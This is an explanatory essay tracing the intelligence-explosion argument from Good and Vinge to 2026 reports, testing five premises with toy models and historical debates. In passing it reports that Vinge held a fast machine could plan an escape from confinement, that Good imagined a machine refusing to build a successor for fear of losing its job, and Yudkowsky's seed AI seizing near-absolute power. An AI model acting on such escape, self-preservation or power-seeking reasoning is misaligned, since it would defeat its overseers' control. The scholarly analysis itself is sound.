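# The intelligence-explosion argument, from I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge to AI company leaders, and the premises it depends on

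## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it famous in 1993 as "the Singularity". The idea now gets serious attention well beyond futurists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

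The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Improving an AI system makes it better at that research.
3. The gain from each round of improvement outruns the growing difficulty of the next.
4. No other input, task or delay holds the loop back.
5. Gains in AI research carry over to general ability, and from there to effects in the world.

The argument's conclusion is that once AI systems do enough of the AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and systems far more capable than any person soon follow.

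I. J. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than its own designers could. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run into a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process because nothing else can replace it. The existence of a loop is also not enough to show that an explosion will follow. For decades, better computer chips have run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI might differ in how large a share of the work of making its successor an AI system could take on.

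### How developers make and improve a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers gather data, mostly text and code, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights a little after each wrong prediction. This first stage, pretraining, uses many thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular kinds of task. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, the model generates attempts and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review. Inference means running the finished model, whether for users or for the company's own researchers.

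The final training run for a released model comes at the end of a long research and development process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the earlier work as experiments at various scales, the production of synthetic data (training material that models generate), and whole models that the company never releases. This earlier work uses most of the computing power, or "compute". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs.

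Most research is therefore trial and error on a limited budget. Someone suggests a change to the training method, someone writes the code, and the team trains one small model with the change and another without it. If the change helps, they try it at a larger scale, where it may stop helping. *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In this account, ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, come years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

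That description matters to the first premise because routine repair is easier to automate than inspiration. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells the machines that would do the work, and how much of AI research is routine is debatable.

Researchers, chips, data and algorithms all go into the process, and the quality of the algorithms is the hardest of these to picture. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. By a simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

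AI could in principle speed up the improvement of chips as well as algorithms. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. This difference leads to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which all the improvement comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays fixed.

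Better software can feed back into AI research in two ways. If a new technique halves the computing power needed to run a model, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, which in effect doubles its automated research staff. If a technique makes training more efficient, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, which improves the quality of that staff. Adding the two kinds of gain together is difficult because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has solved this problem.

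The size of such a workforce is easier to estimate. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate some ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On research tasks with a time limit of up to eight hours, a person's working day, models have produced about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the daily capacity by that average gives about 20 million researchers, perhaps ten times fewer or ten times more. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than present ones. It also leaves out the chips these systems would need for their experiments.

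### Where the loop could weaken

Chan and colleagues name four frictions. One is diminishing returns, which bears on the third premise. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last, and as their numbers grow, they duplicate more of each other's work. The other three frictions bear on the fourth premise. Compute for experiments and data for training may not grow fast enough. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps take time, especially big training runs, which can last three months or more.

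A single task that AI can't speed up can limit how much faster research goes overall. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work instantly, while people take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. Research then goes ten times faster, and further improvements to the AI can't speed it up more while people still do that tenth. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered a mild case of it as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

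The fifth premise could fail even if the loop ran well. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to feed back for algorithms to improve faster and faster. AI systems might become superb at optimising code, mathematics and other work whose results a computer can check easily, while getting better at messier work no faster than before. Even a system with broad abilities would meet delays outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues mention scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

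### A toy example

How much AI ability grows depends heavily on the strength of the loop. Suppose the first round of AI-driven research adds 10 points to a score of AI ability, and each later round adds g times as much as the one before. The number g combines how much the last round improved the AI's research ability, how much harder the next improvement is, and any other obstacles.

| g | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 5 | Gain in round 10 | Total after ten rounds |
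|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | just under 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 20.7 | 51.6 | about 260 |

If g is 0.5, the gains shrink by half each round. They run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20, even after a thousand rounds, although AI is improving AI the whole time. If g is 1, progress is steady, at 10 points per round. If g is 1.2, the gains grow, and the tenth round adds about 52 points. If every round takes six months, that tenth round produces in half a year what would have taken more than two and a half years at the original pace.

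If each point is a fixed percentage improvement, a steady 10 points a round is already exponential growth, and g above 1 is faster than exponential. The three cases then resemble the three regimes that Cunningham and colleagues derive, in which the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls, stays constant or rises as the algorithms get better. The resemblance is loose, because in the standard equations of this kind a weak loop keeps slowing down but has no ceiling such as 20. The usual formal counterpart of g is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

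Most of the dispute about the intelligence explosion is over what g is and whether it stays at that value. If g is 1.2 for the first five rounds and 0.5 from then on, the total levels off at about 95 points, so a burst of progress is followed by very little. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others. As the parts that AI improves need fewer resources, the parts it does not improve come to account for most of the total. Some parts also have low ceilings. If the code that drives the chips already reaches half of the best possible efficiency, research can at most double it. A measurement showing that g is above 1 this year would therefore be important, but we still wouldn't know how far the process will go.

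### Terms that authors use differently

For Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In the toy example, this means that g is above 1 with no new staff or chips. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software intelligence explosion. It can hardly be sufficient, because progress that sped up by 1% a year would meet the definition.

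"Intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean the compression of years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. A hundredfold speed-up that later levelled off would count as an explosion under the first meaning but not the second. The first meaning is more useful because it describes something that could physically happen, and the second can be called "growth to infinity".

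The term used least consistently is "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses it very broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon stop. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase to AI that helps to speed up AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw signs of it. In June, Anthropic reserved the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that it had not yet reached that point. The two statements are compatible, though a reader of both might well think that the company had changed its mind. The plainest working definition is that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which in turn help more. This leaves open how much human work remains and whether the process speeds up, which are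 the matters in dispute.

In mathematics, a "singularity" occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a finite time. If a first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on without end, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The toy example has no singularity, even with g at 1.2, because every round takes the same amount of time and the total is therefore finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; a singularity in a model marks a date before which something the model leaves out must take over. Vinge's Singularity is the point past which people cannot predict events. It requires only minds so far beyond human ones that human forecasts stop working, not an infinite quantity.

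## Good's 1965 argument and Vinge's 1993 essay

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas about AI's dangers. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's warning from the same year that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power, humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled".

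The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, a founder of computing. In 1958 Ulam recalled that they had discussed technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

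I. J. Good supplied the mechanism of machines designing better machines. He had been Turing's chief statistician among the wartime code-breakers at Bletchley Park, where the two played chess and talked about intelligent machines (Barrat, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur" and would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did. He concluded that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

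Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he thought no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a "critical size". The world would then go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore valued work on programming ordinary computers to imitate intelligence, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He was wrong about when machines would become useful, since AI systems were useful and sold widely long before any of them could replace a researcher.

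Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why he thought the last stage would be easy. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years passed in human form. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's intelligence would take many times more resources, but matching a baby Newton's would take only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than in any science before, which does not imply growth to infinity.

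In the same essay he allowed that machines might never reach the level of gifted people, which would keep the loop from starting, though he thought this unlikely. One of the book's associate editors raised a different doubt, writing in a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

### The argument of 1965

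*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

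The start of this inference is fairly sound. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers can manage. If it designs better than they do, it can presumably make something better than itself, provided something better is possible. Its successor is a better designer still and can do the same. But the definition doesn't specify how large these improvements are. In the toy example with g at 0.5, every machine builds a better successor, as Good requires, yet the total gain never passes 20 points. An explosion also requires the third premise, that the gains outrun the growing difficulty, and the fourth, that nothing else holds the loop back. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he argued for neither premise.

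Good's definition also contains much of his conclusion, because a machine that far surpasses everybody has left human intelligence far behind before it designs anything. He still needed to explain how to get there from a machine about as clever as a person, and for this he had only a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. "Fairly probable" is much weaker than "unquestionably", and he gave no calculation to support the factor of two.

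People who quote the famous passage often omit its final condition, that the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not explain how to make the machine docile, and his wording implies that people would not work out how to control it themselves. He did consider a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

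Good was also unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit humanity. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but warned that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or make it redundant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it.

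Most of the paper is about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a large group of neurons that are active together, called a "cell assembly". Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that several assemblies share, and used them to explain how people recall things and understand sentences. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working at once and perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. An ordinary computer would handle the more formal operations. Teachers would train the machine much like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Each time a connection contributed to a success, it would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and unused connections would have a small chance of weakening.

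Good also insisted that the machine would need great skill with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Apart from the radios, the sketch resembles the language models of 2026, which are large neural networks that developers refine by reinforcement. He guessed well at a time when, by his own account in the IBM lecture, most researchers were writing programs to simulate intelligent behaviour rather than imitating the brain. But even if he was right about how to build an intelligent machine, he could be wrong about what it would do next, because the design has no bearing on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

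### From survival to extinction

Good opens the paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this claim with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. In his account, Good had seen computing machines help defeat one mortal threat and hoped that better ones would deal with the rest. In the paper, Good offers little support for the claim beyond remarking that such machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", as well as the new problems the machines would cause.

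In a 1998 autobiographical fragment quoted in the New Statesman (2023), Good wrote of himself in the third person that he "now suspects" the word "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

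The reversal is therefore well attested, but Pendleton's phrase could mislead. Good still believed that machines would surpass people, but he had changed his mind about whether people would survive it. The fear was not new, since he had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier. When Virginia Tech, his university, reissued Good's paper in 2005, its abstract still opened with the original sentence, but a reprint is weak evidence of what he believed by then.

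### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print ten years before his 1993 essay, in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The 1993 essay began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In the essay, Vinge credits Good with "the essence of the runaway" but complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence. Vinge thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

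He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do so.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge was more confident because there were four routes, and all of them would have to fail for the event not to happen. He thought it "very likely" that the route through people and computers working together would be easier than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems of making a mind. But the routes are not fully independent, because by his own account the first three all depend on better computer hardware.

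Vinge also based his dates on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From this trend he concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Setting a date also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and experts disagreed wildly about that. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority conjectured that they might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger one about 50. Vinge expected the software to be difficult too, with many false starts, so he thought thinking machines would appear only after hardware was substantially more powerful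 than a brain.

Vinge used evolution to explain how quickly change could follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can imagine the consequences of an action before they try it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come in the next century. He thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, and that the human era might be over "a month or two" later, or even a day or two.

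The comparison gives a reason to expect faster progress where a mind can test its ideas internally. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on. A chemist who does not know how two substances react cannot find out by imagining the reaction more quickly, and neither can a machine.

Vinge's best-known claim is that nobody can see past the Singularity. He reported that science-fiction writers had already felt this. They had once been free to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their careful extrapolations now ran into an "opaque wall" after a few decades. The claim rests on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at high speed would bring a dog to any human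 insight. He thought that guesses about the period after the Singularity should start from the strong kind, which people are least able to imagine.

Vinge also argued that no one could stop it. He thought advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress would continue, he thought, even if every government understood and greatly feared the threat. Good gave the same reason in 1998 for expecting extinction. This is a serious argument against relying on a ban in one country, but it is weaker against an agreement that all the competitors can verify, a possibility Vinge dismissed without examining it. Vinge also thought that locking the machine up would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have years of subjective time to plan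 an escape.

Yet "maybe it won't happen at all", he conceded. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people assumed, or if machines could not think, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress needed. The result would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. He came back to the possibility in 2007, in a talk to the Long Now Foundation that Vinge lists under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

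### The two texts and the five premises

| Premise | Good in 1965 | Vinge in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can do AI research | True by definition of the machine | Expected once hardware and then software are good enough |
| Improvement makes them better at it | True if "better" covers every intellectual task | Faster thought and faster simulation |
| Gains outrun growing difficulty | No argument | No argument |
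| Nothing else holds the loop back | No argument | Simulation replaces slow trials in the world |
| Gains carry over to general ability and the world | General ability is part of the definition; effects in the world are assumed | Assumed |

Vinge's main addition is speed. He saw "no reason" why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. This leaves sceptics to supply a reason, without giving one for expecting large gains. Faster rounds would make an explosion more sudden if the gains held up, but they would not stop the gains from shrinking. If the first round of the toy example takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into a single year. With g at 0.5, the total is still below 20 points, and the machines just reach their limit sooner.

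### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the concept properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, though Good was not among them. Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks.

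Hanson's own comment addressed the missing account of returns. He argued that an explosion requires assuming that making oneself 1% smarter stays equally hard as one gets smarter, when usually the easy improvements come first. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips, because the designs had become harder too. He added that a one-off increase in thinking speed should produce a one-off jump in output, not a permanently higher growth rate. His comment was the most damaging of the replies because it gave historical cases where the kind of loop Good described had not led to an explosion. The cases are not decisive, because people still did much of the work in all of them.

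The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He also argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for slower people to cooperate. His first point is weaker because researchers can copy and alter a program far more easily than a brain, so our failure to redesign ourselves is poor evidence about machines. His second is stronger because any mind would have to wait for experiments, however it is built.

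Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected on mathematical grounds that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity. If a quantity x grows at the rate x², it becomes infinite in a finite time. If some drag makes the rate x² − cx³, where c is a small positive number, x levels off at 1/c. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and had never meant otherwise. The objection therefore doesn't rule out his Singularity, because a plateau at 1/c could still be far above the human level.

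Several of the commentators disputed the idea that the world after the Singularity is unpredictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a very strong claim, since it means that knowledge of that world is impossible, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it, he argued, would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He thought people could predict a good deal from the values the builders gave the machine. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict, as it usually does, with no sharp cutoff, because a mind capable of abstract thought can understand something of a much better one. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they have no abstract thought at all.

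Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding, but he mainly defended the milder claim that progress after their arrival would be harder to understand than progress before it. He also offered a reason why the Singularity might fail, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the best achievable performance of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same amount of performance, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear progress in what it can do. He did not claim that this was true, but it is the closest he came in the exchange to stating a law of returns, and it counts against his position. In September 1998 he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and a failure to manage the complexity of software as the second most likely.

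Hanson ended the debate disappointed because he had hoped for a definite theory to criticise. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge had separate views about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he would not defend them in detail.

### The forecasts against the record

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In a 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper he was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, would appear within the twentieth century. As of December 2026 no such machine exists, although AI systems surpass the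 cleverest people at many intellectual activities. These errors count against his judgement of how hard the machine would be to build, but they don't refute his argument, which is about what happens once it exists.

Vinge's forecast has held up better. The period he gave runs until 2030, and hardware progress did not level off in the early 2000s, as he expected it to if the forecast was going to fail. Of his four routes, AI has advanced fastest, although he thought merging people with computers would be easier. It is harder to judge whether the event he predicted has already happened, because "greater-than-human intelligence" is a looser standard than Good's, and some would say that the best systems of 2026 meet it. If they do, his forecast of the aftermath looks doubtful, because he expected the human era to end within months at most, and people still run the companies that build these systems.

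## How later writers turned the idea into a theory

Good and Vinge gave no equations for how fast the loop would run. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, had published equations for this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), eight years before Vinge's essay. The paper calculates how the price of computing would change once machines joined the computer scientists who were lowering it.

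The simplest version of his idea is in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose researchers working at human speed double the speed of computers in two years, and AI systems of the same ability then take over the work. After the first doubling these systems run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Researchers' speed afterwards |
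|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times human |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3½ years | 8 times |
| 5th | 6½ weeks | 3 years 10½ months | 32 times |
| 10th | a day and a half | a day and a half short of 4 years | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about a million times |

Each doubling takes as long as all the later ones combined, so the infinite series fits into four years. It fails as a forecast because nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, as the last row requires. The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but Ord points out that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital.

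The series is not in Solomonoff's article, although the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky opened a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, with it. Solomonoff's artificial scientists grow in number, not in speed. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. He let x stand for the computing power a dollar buys, and R for the yearly spending on AI workers. His two equations are:

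- dc/dt = R·x (money buys workers, and more of them as computing gets cheaper)
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c (the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of workers)

He set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size doubles x every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c², a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date.

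That date depends surprisingly little on money. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community (R = 1), the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half. Computing gets cheaper even while people do nearly all the work, so a project that spends less still reaches the same point, but later.

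Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He used ten thousand such machines to represent the computer science community, and they would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 gives the 11-year case. He didn't believe the end of the calculation, remarking that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the effect to people receiving relativity, cars, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

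He also identified the assumption his theory depended on most, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". This assumption is the third premise missing from Good's argument, and the constant A represents it. If each doubling of x needs more work than the last, A falls over time and the explosion may not happen.

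### Moravec and Kurzweil on infinity

The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken such assumptions and still reach infinity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips improving by a constant percentage a year. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If both contribute, growth looks like Moore's law for a long time and then accelerates without limit.

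Moravec thought the fixed factor was "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when speed was the square of knowledge, but not when speed was proportional to it.

Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to one equation, dx/dt = xᵖ. Growth is exponential when p = 1, but x reaches infinity in a finite time when p is even slightly above 1. The closer p is to 1, the longer this takes. If the unit of time is the period in which exponential growth multiplies x by about 2.7, x reaches infinity after 10 units for p = 1.1 and after 100 for p = 1.01.

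This threshold matters less in practice than it appears to. After ten units of time, the exponential has multiplied x by about 22,000, and the curve with p = 1.01 has multiplied it by about 38,000. Only the second curve becomes infinite in a finite time, but anyone living through those ten units would have trouble telling the two apart. Moravec also found that multiplying x by a term that rises with its logarithm produces growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

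In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing speed was growing double exponentially, meaning that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s, and later every year.

In Kurzweil's model, Good's loop, in which better computers help engineers design better computers, yields only ordinary exponential growth, at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate rises because outside spending on computing also grows exponentially. His equations then give double-exponential growth, although the formula he prints as their solution grows more slowly. His case for the future therefore depends on a trend in hardware prices continuing through one new technology after another, which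 is a much weaker foundation than a mechanism.

Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean change so rapid that it ruptures human history, and he insisted that growth rates "remain finite". In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to explain "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Vinge had also come to sort forecasts by speed. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* listed Kurzweil and Moravec under "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years, as opposed to a "hard takeoff" over a very short time.

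### One program or the whole economy

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, was the leading advocate of the idea of a hard takeoff. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a single "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, which becomes superintelligent and soon gains nearly absolute physical power. He contrasted a takeoff lasting months or years with one lasting weeks or hours, and wrote that a self-modifying program might start the process before it had general intelligence.

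He gave two reasons for planning around the fast case. The first was caution, since someone designing a bridge should assume far more traffic than someone forecasting its toll revenue. The second was that he thought the fast case was the most likely, which needs separate support. He argued that transistors are faster than neurons and that hardware is easy to add. Both are real advantages, but they don't show how hard each improvement would be to find.

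Early attempts at self-improving programs had discouraging results. According to Solomonoff, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko invented rules of thumb and did well in several fields, but it could not devise good rules for itself.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge, debated the subject on the blog they shared. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project, starting small, could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined.

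Hanson argued that it couldn't, because innovation comes mostly in small pieces from a great many people. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates the view with gears leading to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. No single innovation puts its owner far ahead, because rivals copy it or buy it, and the owner usually earns more by selling it than by hoarding it. A project that cut itself off would have to match the rest of the world's progress alone. Hanson also thought that a mind's power lies largely in the many particular things it knows, which no team can replace with one clever design. Farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously without letting one small group take over the world.

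Yudkowsky replied that in those cases people had used their tools to make better tools, but the human brain doing the inventing had stayed the same. In the post *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined giving the engineers at Intel, the chip maker, sealed computers from ten years in the future. He expected this to speed up chip progress very little, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, every faster chip would speed up all of their thinking. This answers part of Hanson's 1998 objection that better computers had never made chip design accelerate. It also makes the result depend on how complete the automation is, because faster chips would not shorten the time engineers still spend waiting for factories and experiments.

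Developments since then have favoured Hanson's view of where progress comes from. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that the Transformer was one simple idea, and that a few very large companies now account for most of the work. The record also doesn't cover the disputed case, in which AI does most of the research, because people did most of it throughout this period.

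### Returns on thought, and Bostrom's formula

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the dispute so that evidence could bear on it. He treated thinking as an investment. A system uses cognitive work to improve its own cognition, and the improvement yields some amount of further cognitive work, which the system can reinvest. The outcome depends on this return, which corresponds to g in the toy example.

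Yudkowsky's main evidence that it might hold up came from human evolution. Brains grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's over several million years, so natural selection must have kept favoring larger brains despite their drawbacks. Natural selection itself did not improve as brains did. Yudkowsky inferred that if a process that stayed the same could produce steady gains, a process that improved along with its product should produce accelerating ones.

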